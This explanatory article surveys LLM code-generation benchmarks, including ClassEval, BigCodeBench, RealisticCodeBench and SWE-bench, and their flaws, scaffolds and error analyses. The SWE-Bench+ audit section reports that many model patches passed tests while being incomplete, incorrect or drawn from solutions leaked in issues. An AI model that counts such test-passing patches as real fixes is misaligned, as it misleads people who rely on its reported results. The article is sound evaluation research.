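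In the tests, every model did best on methods whose reference solution calls no other method in the class. The average success rate across models was 27.7% for methods that call one other method and 27.6% for those that call two. The difficulty seems to come from making any such call, with a second call adding little.

The researchers also sorted the errors Python reported when it ran the incorrect classes. About half were attribute errors, in which the code tries to use a field or method the object does not have. Another third were type errors, such as passing a method the wrong number of inputs. These figures combine all 11 models, most of them much weaker than GPT-4, so they don't show what kinds of mistakes GPT-4 made.

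One published example, from GPT-3.5, shows how a model can misread a data structure. The class stores the normal range of the body mass index for men and women:

```python
self.BMI_std = [{"male": [20, 25]}, {"female": [19, 24]}]
```

This is a list of two dictionaries, with one key each. GPT-3.5 looked up the range like this:

```python
bmi_std = self.BMI_std[0][self.sex]
```

The `[0]` selects the first dictionary, which has only the key "male", so the code works for men but stops with a key error for women. GPT-3.5 treated the data as if both keys were in the same dictionary, a more common way to store them, even though the skeleton it was given showed the real structure.

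### Faults in the benchmark and the value of tests

Some of the failures on ClassEval came from errors in the benchmark. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found descriptions that omitted necessary conditions, examples that called missing methods, and tests that depended on the current time. One test for the area of a sphere called the method for the area of a circle. The vending machine skeleton in the original ClassEval paper also contains a mistake, perhaps only a misprint. It creates the inventory as an empty list and the balance as an empty dictionary, but the examples use a dictionary for the inventory and a number for the balance.

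Liang and colleagues repaired the benchmark and ran eight newer models on both versions. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open Chinese model, had the best score for whole classes on the original version, at 47%. With holistic generation, the repairs raised scores by an average of 8 percentage points. Much of that came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 25% to 57%, while the others gained between 0 and 9 points. Such a large change in one model suggests that the original harness mishandled its output. GPT-4 was not among the eight, but its 37% probably understates its ability by at least a few points.

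The repairs also cut the average advantage of writing a class all at once (holistic generation) over writing it method by method (incremental generation) from 9.8 to 4.9 points. Incremental generation is more sensitive to a faulty description because each later method builds on the code before it.

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether models write better classes when they can see some tests first. Liang and colleagues used a scaffold with these steps:

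1. The model reads the skeleton and decides which methods depend on others, so that it can write those others first.
2. It writes one method, with that method's tests, usually four, included in the prompt.
3. The scaffold runs these tests. If any fail, the model diagnoses the fault and tries again, up to three times.
4. When all the methods are finished, the researchers score the class with a separate set of hidden tests.

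The scaffold raised the share of correct classes by 12 to 26 percentage points over each model's best result without it. Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B both reached the highest score, 71%.

Repairing failed code explains only part of the gain. gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 45% to 71%, but only 12 classes needed any repair. Most of its methods passed the visible tests on the first attempt. The tests in the prompt probably helped by showing exactly what each method had to do, which the descriptions had left unclear. Some of the original failures may therefore reflect missing information more than a lack of programming skill. Programmers who write tests first supply that information, but not every project has such tests.

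Calls between methods remained difficult. With the scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash completed 80.0% of the classes without such calls and 63.6% of those with them. In the planning step for the vending machine, all eight models put `add_item` before `restock_item`, apparently because people add a product to a machine before they restock it. However, `restock_item` should come first because `add_item` calls it in the reference solution.

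### Larger classes in 2026

*ClassEval-Pro*, published in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Its classes are much larger, averaging more than 110 lines and about nine methods. Its creators took code from GitHub projects started in 2025 or later and combined classes, often from different fields. One task might join a tool for writing database queries to a game player's inventory. Language models wrote the tests and reference solutions. The researchers kept a task only if its solution passed every test, which removed any task that the model writing the solutions could not solve.

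They tested five models, with these results for a single attempt at the whole class:

| Model | Methods correct | Whole classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83.0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.3% | 27.9% |

The best score is only about 9 points above GPT-4's on the original ClassEval, but the tasks are harder. Qwen3-480B got 84.2% of the methods right, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4, and each class required about twice as many correct methods. If errors were independent, a model with 84.2% accuracy would get about 21% of nine-method classes entirely right. The actual share was higher, so errors clustered in some classes here too.

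Some models' scores depended heavily on how they generated the class. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 48.4%, the highest score in the study, when it wrote methods before the ones they call. GPT-5.1 did best in the opposite order, scoring 37.3%, up from 27.9% when it generated the whole class at once. Its low whole-class score is therefore partly a result of the generation approach, and a poor basis for ranking it below the much smaller Qwen3-30B.

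When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each part without seeing the others, its score fell to 1.3%. One class failed because its constructor stored a value as `_session_id` and a method later tried to read it as `session_id`.

The researchers also examined 500 classes in which some methods worked but the class as a whole failed. They attributed 56.2% of the failures to logic errors, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing. In one case, a method checked whether a user existed but not whether the user was offline. Another 38.0% were dependency errors, such as adding a required input to a method, which breaks any code that calls it in the original way. Syntax errors made up only 0.6%, but the sample excluded classes in which a syntax error had stopped everything from running.

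### Classes from real projects

ClassEval's classes are self-contained, but classes in real projects often rely on code elsewhere in the project. For *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) took 400 classes from open-source projects, removed the code inside the methods, and asked seven models to fill it in. The models passed 84% to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but only 25% to 34% on the real classes.

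These figures are the average share of tests passed in each class, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 37%. A class that passes 30 of its 33 tests counts as 91% in this average but as a failure in the scoring by Du and colleagues. The difference between ClassEval and the real classes is still very large.

Missing information probably explains part of it. The models received only the skeleton, not the surrounding project. In one example from the paper, a method must return a website's domain name, which the original code does by calling `get_domain`, a function the skeleton does not mention. A programmer on the project could look it up, but the model had to guess. Rahman and colleagues found a gap of similar size among classes with few links to other code, so missing context may not be the whole explanation. They accept that their study cannot separate the effect of missing context from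 a lack of programming skill.

The tests are another weakness. A program called Pynguin generated them automatically, and they ran only 58.7% of the branches in the real classes. Automatic tests can also check for details of the original code that its description never required. Removing all the descriptions from the skeletons lowered the models' scores by at most about 3 percentage points, which suggests that these tests may have done so. If they mainly checked whether a class did what its description asked, the drop should have been larger, unless the method names had already made the purpose clear.

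Contamination does not seem to explain the results. Half of the real classes came from an older collection of code that developers often use to train models, and half from projects started after March 2025. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves.

The errors differed in kind as well as number. On ClassEval, 72% of errors were wrong results. Attribute and type errors together made up less than 5% of errors on ClassEval but about 70% on the real classes. ClassEval is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can manage state it can see in full, but a weak guide to how it will handle objects defined elsewhere.

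*OpenClassGen* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, presents a collection of 324,843 real classes. They tried three models on 300 of these classes, again with automatically generated tests. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 36% of the tests, Qwen-3-Coder 35% and OpenAI's o4-mini 29%. The researchers call the 33% average a conservative lower bound, because a correct class can fail an unsuitable test.

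All these scores are from models released before the strongest ones of late 2026. The newest model tested was GPT-5 in the first study of real classes, GPT-5.1 in ClassEval-Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash in the study of test-driven generation. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so their results don't measure how well current models write classes.

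## Code that must use libraries correctly

ClassEval's prompts showed the model most of the fields and methods it needed, but a prompt rarely includes a library's code. Without documentation, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how each library function behaves. GPT-4 solved 57.2% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of this skill, while human experts averaged 97% on a sample of them.

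### What a library call requires

One BigCodeBench task concerns the ages of a company's employees. The function receives a dictionary of departments and their staff numbers. It must give each employee in the department "EMP$$" a random age from 22 to 60, then return the mean, the median and a list of the modes, which are the most common ages. This short program does so:

```python
def task_func(dict1):
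    ages = [random.randint(22, 60) for _ in range(dict1["EMP$$"])]
    return statistics.mean(ages), statistics.median(ages), statistics.multimode(ages)
```

Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, the documentation for one of the harnesses that run the benchmark, reproduces the prompt with its worked example. The example generates random ages for ten employees, using a fixed starting value, called a seed, to make the results repeatable. The ages are 46, 48, 24, 38, 54, 53, 47, 41, 52 and 44, with a mean of 44.7 and a median of 46.5. No age occurs twice, so all ten are modes.

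The logic is easy, but a programmer can still get the library calls wrong in several ways.

| What the programmer must know | Plausible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which function to call and what it returns | `statistics.mode` instead of `multimode` | A single age, 46, instead of a list of ten |
| How a function treats its arguments | `random.randrange(22, 60)` | No employee can ever be 60 |
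| Side effects | Drawing ages for another department first | Different ages for "EMP$$", because each draw advances the random number generator |
| Errors | Passing a department with no employees | `mean` stops with an error |
| Version | Running the code on Python 3.7 | `multimode` does not exist yet |

The `randrange` mistake is hard to catch. With the seed in the example, the faulty program produces the same ten ages as the correct one, because none of them is 60. A test that runs every branch can also miss the mistake, since both programs have the same branches.

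### BigCodeBench and GPT-4's scores

*BigCodeBench* (Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries. Each task has an average of 5.6 tests, fewer than in HumanEval, but the tests cover a larger share of the code's branches (99%). The tasks include 723 different library calls, according to the *BigCodeBench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, another evaluation harness.

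GPT-4 helped write the *BigCodeBench* benchmark. According to Walker (2024), the team started with short requests and one-line solutions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GPT-4 expanded these into full tasks, while 20 experienced Python programmers guided it and added tests. Other experts then cross-checked the results.

The benchmark has two versions with the same tasks and tests. The Complete version gives the model a detailed description, usually with a worked example. The Instruct version gives a shorter request in ordinary language, without examples. In the task about ages, the Instruct version still specifies a "list of mode(s)" but doesn't show that ten different ages count as ten modes.

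BigCode, which runs the official leaderboard, gives each model one attempt per task and takes the most likely token at each step. These were some of the scores in June 2024:

| Model | Complete | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 57.2% | 46.0% |

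The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.7% on HumanEval in Li and Murr's tests, about 25 points more than on the Complete version. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved only about 44 more Complete tasks than GPT-4.

The human score of 97% is an average across 11 experts, each of whom attempted a sample of the tasks. It shows that most of the sampled tasks can be solved, but it is a less exact standard for the models, which attempted all 1,140. The models also could not run their code before submitting it, while programmers normally run theirs and look up functions they have forgotten. If the experts worked that way, some of the gap between their scores and the models' comes from the difference in working conditions.

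Missing information also lowers the Instruct scores. The number of tasks that no model solved rose from 149 in Complete to 278 in Instruct. At least 129 tasks were therefore solved by some model given the full description, but by none given only the short request.

### How GPT-4's programs failed

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) separated programs that crash from programs that run but give a wrong result. Of GPT-4's 1,140 programs on the Instruct version, 79.6% ran and 46.0% were correct. About 383 ran but failed the tests and about 233 stopped with an error, so most of the failures would have given a user no error message.

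The researchers then looked for "imaginary features", which are functions, arguments or whole libraries that don't exist. They counted four kinds of Python error as signs of these: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute and a wrong type. These errors made up 36.6% of GPT-4's crashes, or about 7.5% of all its answers (0.366 × 20.4%). The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 8.1% to 40% of responses across models and benchmarks. But the 8.1% figure also appears in the results as GPT-4's share of errors on another benchmark, so the abstract seems to report shares of errors as shares of responses.

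Even 7.5% is probably too high for features that GPT-4 really invented. The researchers examined 200 of these errors on BigCodeBench by hand, taken equally from GPT-4 and three other models. They traced about half to the benchmark itself:

| Cause | Share of the errors examined |
|---|---|
| The program lost track of how its data changed | 34.2% |
| Unclear description of the output | 26.6% |
| Tests that accept only one of several valid solutions | 11.6% |
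| Unclear description of the input | 7.5% |
| Faulty reasoning about the data | 7.5% |
| Errors in the tests | 6.5% |
| Wrong use of the library's own definitions | 6.0% |

Some prompts, for example, mention a "dataset" without specifying what kind of object it is. The model writes code for a table, but the tests supply an array of numbers. Another task is to give a chart a title. A program can do this in more than one valid way, but the test checks for only one.

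Correct programs can also fail tests because of small numerical differences. Inspect Evals lists a test that rejected GPT-4o's answer of 110.994 because the answer had to match 111.000 to two decimal places. In another task, the benchmark's own solution failed some of the tests.

These faults make GPT-4's 46.0% understate its ability somewhat, but they don't explain most of the gap. Miranda-Pena and colleagues removed 6.1% of the BigCodeBench questions as unclear or wrongly tested, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Their percentages describe only one type of crash and don't explain why 383 programs ran but gave wrong results.

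### Invented and outdated functions

An invented call often looks reasonable. One model passed an argument called `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a tool that counts words in documents. The tool has no such argument, though it does have one called `token_pattern`.

Other calls are outdated. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, a small open model passed the argument `use_line_collection` to the charting library Matplotlib. Miranda-Pena and colleagues classify the argument as imaginary, but older versions of Matplotlib did accept it. The model had probably learned it from code written for those versions. A benchmark that runs on one fixed set of library versions can't distinguish outdated calls from imaginary ones, although they need different remedies. A programmer can fix an outdated call by installing the older version or looking up what replaced it.

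Inventing a whole library is more dangerous. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), cited by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, found that GPT-4 Turbo invented libraries 4% of the time and the small open model CodeLlama 7B did so 26% of the time. An attacker who notices that models often recommend the same nonexistent library can publish malicious code under that name, and anyone who follows the model's advice then installs it.

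### Code that works but misuses a library

A program can call real functions, return the right answer and still use a library incorrectly. This invented Java method reads the first byte of a file:

```java
int firstByte(String path) throws IOException {
    RandomAccessFile file = new RandomAccessFile(path, "r");
    int value = file.readByte();
    file.close();
    return value;
}
```

With an ordinary file, the method returns the right value and closes the file, so a simple unit test would pass. If the file is empty, `readByte` throws an exception and Java leaves the method before reaching `close`, so the file stays open. One file left open does little harm, but a server that runs for months may reach the limit on open files and stop working.

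In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2023) measured how often models make such mistakes. They collected 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java APIs (application programming interfaces, the parts of a library that other programs can call). They used 41 rules for these APIs, such as closing a file after writing to it, checking that a file exists before creating it, and handling errors from certain calls. Their software extracted the sequence of calls from each model's answer and compared it with the rules, without running the code.

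GPT-4 broke a rule in 62.1% of its answers. Among answers that compiled, the rate was 68.8%. GPT-3.5 did better, partly because fewer of its answers compiled. The table shows the share of all answers with a misuse, depending on what else was in the prompt.

| Model | No example | Example with an unrelated API | Correct example with the same API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.1% | 64.3% | 49.2% |
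| GPT-3.5 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 31.1% |

Zhong and Wang measured GPT-4's 62.1% misuse rate only on questions whose human answers on Stack Overflow contained a misuse, so it is not GPT-4's rate on ordinary questions. An earlier study they cite found misuse in 31% of the site's code examples, but that study did not select examples for misuse, so we can't conclude from the two rates that GPT-4 was worse than people.

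Code can also break a rule without having a bug. For example, a program can skip checking that a value exists because it has just created that value. The rules miss some real faults, too. In Zhong and Wang's example of correct file handling, `close` comes after `read` inside the same error-handling block, so if reading fails, Java skips `close`, as in the method above.

The GPT-3.5 answers that Zhong and Wang published also misuse `PrintWriter`, which writes text to a file. They create it from a file name and the value `true`, a combination that `PrintWriter` doesn't accept, though the similar `FileWriter` does. Zhong and Wang criticise these answers only for not handling errors. Checking the order of calls can therefore find careless habits, but it can't replace compiling and running the code.

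### Tasks that programmers gave to models

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *RealisticCodeBench* from code that programmers had obtained from a model and decided to keep, whereas BigCodeBench's tasks began as questions that people asked each other. The researchers searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and found more than 2,100 samples. After removing trivial, repetitive and untestable ones, they changed the requirements so that models could not just recall the original code. Thirteen engineers then judged whether each task was realistic. The final set has 376 problems, 361 of them in Python, in areas such as file handling, text processing and charts.

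The researchers compared 12 models' scores on the Python problems with their scores on HumanEval. GPT-4 was not among them. For eight models, a higher HumanEval score went with a proportionally higher score on the realistic tasks. The other four did much worse than their HumanEval scores suggested:

| Model | HumanEval | RealisticCodeBench, Python |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX4 | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 78.6% | 45.2% |
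| Llama 3.1 | 72.6% | 44.9% |
| Phi-3 | 61.0% | 42.7% |

DeepSeek-Coder's lead over Phi-3 shrank from 17.6 points to 2.5, so someone choosing between small open models by their HumanEval scores could easily have overestimated the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers had trained some models too closely on HumanEval-style problems, or on the HumanEval problems themselves, but they did not test these explanations separately.

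GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 74.5% in Python. When asked to check whether a text is a valid latitude or longitude, it checked that the text was a number but not that a latitude lies between −90 and 90. It wrote a correct version once the prompt included an invalid value such as 91.5. As in BigCodeBench, some failures came from requirements the model had to guess.

The harness's limit of 512 tokens per answer may also have lowered the scores, since the reference solutions average 35 lines in Python and 55 in Java, and the longest has 205 lines. GPT-4.1 scored only 53.8% in Java. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap between the languages to Python's simpler syntax and larger share of the training data, but the token limit may also have cut off more of the Java programs.

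### Whether documentation and running the code closed the gap

Documentation helps most when it includes an example. In Zhong and Wang's tests, one correct example cut the share of GPT-3.5's answers that misused a library from 49.8% to 31.1%. Stating the rules in words instead did not reduce the rate, which was 51.9%. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that Eghbali and Pradel (2024) reduced invented calls by only 3% when they gave models relevant entries from library references.

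Miranda-Pena and colleagues converted library documentation into a grammar and prevented three small open models from writing any call that did not fit it. On BigCodeBench, this raised Gemma2 2B's score from 10.0% to 11.5% but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 40.9% to 38.5%. Documentation is often incomplete, so the grammar also blocked some valid calls. In the stem plot example, the grammar removed the outdated argument, but the model still did not make the plot horizontal.

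Running the code gave GPT-4 only a small gain in the same study. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair each program that had crashed, using its error message. The share of GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs that ran rose from 79.6% to 82.6%, and the share that were correct rose from 46.0% to 47.2%, a gain of about 14 tasks. On ODEX, a set of shorter tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 35.2% to 43.2%. The method could not help with programs that ran but gave wrong results, because they produced no error message. A model that also writes its own tests might catch some of those.

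The official BigCodeBench results are too old to show how far current models have closed the gap. The best score on the full Complete version is still GPT-4o's 61.1% from June 2024. The newest official results, from April 2025, cover only BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with an average of 35.8% over the two versions. The scores are lower because the tasks are harder. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) explains that the team picked tasks that resemble real Stack Overflow questions, need more than two libraries, have long solutions, and were too hard for more than half of the models on the leaderboard.

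Newer benchmarks give mixed evidence. In *DevBench* (2026), which covers six programming languages, the leading models solved 33% to 38% of the tasks on using APIs. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 43.5%. The tasks are deliberately hard, so these scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 57.2%, and the results do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tests code for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each implemented 82.4% of the functions correctly in a single response. The study also tested some models with scaffolds. On the harder of two measures, the OpenHands scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.4% to 72.4% and Claude Opus 5 from 65.9% to 78.8%, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 38.8% to 37.6%. Running and revising code can therefore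 raise a strong model's score by far more than the 1.2 points that repair added for GPT-4, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

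## Changing an existing software project

In the tasks described so far, the model had to write new code and was told where it would go. Programmers also have to change existing projects, where they must first find the code responsible for a problem. SWE-bench tests this with bug reports and feature requests from real projects. GPT-4 solved under 2% of the tasks it tried when it was given the right files and had to answer in a single reply. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% with a scaffold that let it search the project and run code. By June 2026, the best reported score on a filtered version of the benchmark was 95%.

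### How a SWE-bench task is built

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) used the public records of 12 Python projects on GitHub, including Matplotlib and the web framework Django. Users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. To resolve the issue, a programmer submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every task in which the software failed to install or no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests used a function that the fix had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

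For each task, the model receives the issue text and the repository (the project's files) as it stood just before the human fix. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

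The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An average project has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,010 files, while the average human fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files.

### From a bug report to a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a short task called django-11099. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Two classes check usernames, one for basic Latin characters and one for all alphabets, and both used this pattern:

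```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the plus sign after them means "one or more". The symbols `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the username. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a text. The human fix replaced it in both classes with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end:

```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
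+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

These invented usernames show what each kind of test would check.

| Username | Correct result | Before the fix | After the fix | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `maria` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass-to-pass |
| `maria` plus a line break | Reject | Accept | Reject | Fail-to-pass |
| `maria lopez` | Reject | Reject | Reject | Pass-to-pass |

The change is tiny. Most of the work is finding the right file among the roughly 6,400 in an average Django repository in the benchmark, and noticing that two classes need the same correction.

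A model can also find the right function and change it incorrectly. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, one section was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a test that ran with the setting off.

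### GPT-4's first results

Jimenez and colleagues gave the models no tools. Whole projects were far too long for GPT-4, which could take in 32,768 tokens, so a search program chose files that shared words with the issue. To measure how much this search mattered, the researchers also gave the models exactly the files that the human fix had changed. In a third setup, they cut those files down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side. They ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks in the first two setups to save money.

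| What GPT-4 received | Tasks | Patches that could be applied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files found by search | 574 | 85 (14.8%) | 0 |
| Files changed in the human fix | 574 | 195 (34.0%) | 10 (1.74%) |
| Only the lines around the fix | 2,294 | 1,116 (48.6%) | 78 (3.40%) |

In about half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing, so GPT-4 had little chance of solving them. Giving it the right files helped only slightly. In about 16% of tasks, those files did not fit into its prompt. Many of its patches were also in the wrong format, which requires exact copies of the surrounding lines and correct line numbers. Of the 195 patches that the harness could apply, 121 first needed automatic repair.

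Formatting explains only part of the result, because just 10 of those 195 patches solved the issue. Claude 2, an Anthropic model that could take in 100,000 tokens, did better but solved only 4.8% of all tasks when given the right files.

### Writing one function in a known place

GPT-4 did much better when it only had to write one function inside an existing project. On *DevEval*, which has 1,825 such tasks from 115 projects, its best score was 53.04%. This is 14 percentage points below the HumanEval score OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but far above any of its SWE-bench scores. GPT-4 therefore had less trouble using a project's code than working out what to change in it, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

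Results of this kind depend on which version of the project the model sees. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that many benchmarks, including CoderEval, remove a function from the latest version of a project and ask the model to write it again. The rest of the project may contain code written years after the function. In one Django example, the target function dates from January 2019, but the search program gave the model a similar function from September 2022.

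The researchers built 400 tasks in Python and Java and restored each project to its state just before the function to be written was added. They then compared models' scores on these versions with their scores on the latest versions. Across seven models, including GPT-4, and several ways of choosing the context, using the latest version inflated scores by 10.0% to 61.1% in relative terms. A model with a true score of 20% would therefore appear to score between 22% and 32%.

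Restoring the old version lowered success by an average of 14.0% for functions that used only their own class and 30.9% for those that used code outside it. Later versions can also put a model at a disadvantage. Another Django function, from 2015, closely resembled existing code that programmers later deleted, so a model working from the latest version could not use that code as a guide. SWE-bench avoids both problems by restoring the project to the version before the fix.

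### What SWE-agent added

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 Turbo work on each issue in many small steps. In each step, the model writes a short plan and one command. The scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the next prompt. This continues until the model submits its changes or has used $4 of computing.

A successful run on the username bug might go like this:

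1. The model writes a short program that submits a username with a line break, runs it and sees that Django accepts the name.
2. It searches the project for "UsernameValidator" and opens the file it finds.
3. It replaces the faulty line in both classes.
4. It runs its program again, sees that Django now rejects the name, and submits the changes.

Yang and colleagues found that real runs usually began with reproducing the bug or searching for its source, and then alternated between editing and running code.

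A model can view and edit files through the ordinary Linux command line, but SWE-agent's commands are simpler. Its file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and then shows the result, so the model doesn't have to write a correctly formatted patch. A linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it, rejects edits that would break the file. SWE-agent also shortens older output so that it doesn't fill up the prompt.

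The researchers measured how much these parts helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks from the benchmark. All the results below are for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Setup | Solved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Files found by search, single reply | 2.7% |
| Linux command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without the edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent without the linter | 15.0% |
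| SWE-agent without the search commands | 15.7% |

Just over half of the total gain came from being able to run commands at all, and the rest came from making the commands easier to use. But when the search command showed its results one at a time, the model often looked through every one and used up its budget, and the score fell to 12.0%, lower than with no search command. The smaller differences are uncertain, since one percentage point is only three tasks.

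GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks (12.47%) on the full SWE-bench with SWE-agent, compared with 30 (1.31%) when it had to answer in a single reply using files found by search. Its low first score was therefore partly due to the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the codebase. Better scaffolds raised its scores further. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the benchmark, depending on the scaffold.

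Even with SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo failed about seven in eight tasks on the full benchmark. But with the same scaffold, it repaired 87.7% of the Python programs in HumanEvalFix, which consists of HumanEval functions with deliberate bugs, like the faulty version of `has_close_elements`. This is one of the most direct comparisons between short and realistic tasks, because the model and scaffold were the same.

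Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause. In 52.0% of them, the model wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, it got stuck in a series of failed edits. A larger budget would probably not have helped much, because 93% of the successful runs on the full benchmark finished before using up their budget.

### How many of the 286 fixes were right

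A patch can pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the 286 tasks that SWE-agent and GPT-4 Turbo had reportedly solved. They found records confirming that all the tests had passed for 251 of these tasks. Three of the researchers independently compared each of those 251 patches with the human fix.

| Finding | Patches |
|---|---|
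| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 |
| The fix was incomplete | 37 |
| The fix was incorrect | 32 |
| The patch changed different files or functions | 9 |
| The fix was correct but different from the human one | 76 |
| The fix was correct and more thorough | 15 |

Only the 91 patches in the last two rows counted as real solutions, which lowered the score from 12.47% to 3.97% (91 / 2,294). Elsewhere, the paper gives a score of 5.49%, which comes from subtracting only the 160 rejected patches from the original 286 and so treats the 35 unexamined patches as correct.

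The 3.97% figure is probably too low. Programmers in real projects also receive issues that suggest a solution, and they still have to find the right place in the code and make the change. Counting those 82 patches as solved, while still rejecting the faulty ones, would raise the figure to 7.5%. GPT-4 Turbo also may not have seen all the leaked solutions. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive the comments on an issue, but Jimenez and colleagues stored many of these comments separately and did not use them in their experiments. Yang and colleagues mention only the issue description.

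Some of the audit's judgements are also doubtful. One Django issue asked for a way to go through an ordered set in reverse. The set stores its items as dictionary keys. The human fix reversed the dictionary, while GPT-4 Turbo's patch reversed the dictionary's keys. The audit marks the patch as incorrect, but reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so both versions should give the same items.

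Aleithan and colleagues also collected 548 issues created after the models' training cutoffs and removed any that contained a solution. GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent correctly solved only three of them (0.55%). The low score does not prove that the model had memorised the older fixes, because the new set leaves out Django, which supplied more than a third of the original tasks. The published results are inconsistent too, since the categories for SWE-agent's patches add up to 20 but the table gives a total of 32. Yang and colleagues had also found no relationship between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success on the original benchmark.

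The audit covered only patches that had passed the tests, so it excluded any correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. It could therefore lower the score but not raise it.

### How SWE-bench Verified was made

OpenAI found that wrongly rejected patches were also a serious problem. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reported that the `copy` setting had no effect. The hidden test checks for an exactly worded warning that the setting will be removed in a later version. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the model cannot see.

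To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with Jimenez and colleagues and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI admitted this filter was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

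GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold. Verified has fewer long tasks, which could account for some of the increase. Reviewers estimated that 45 of its 500 tasks (9%) would take a programmer more than an hour, compared with 22% in the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks of every length.

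The new version still included issues that contained their own solutions. According to Aleithan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent solved 112 tasks in Verified (22.4%), and for 37 of these the solution was available in the issue or its comments. By their strict standard, the model's score was 10.0%.

### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress, and scores rose quickly. The table gives the best result known at each date, except in the first two rows. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports the figure for June 2026.

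| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | 22.4% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best model | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best model | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

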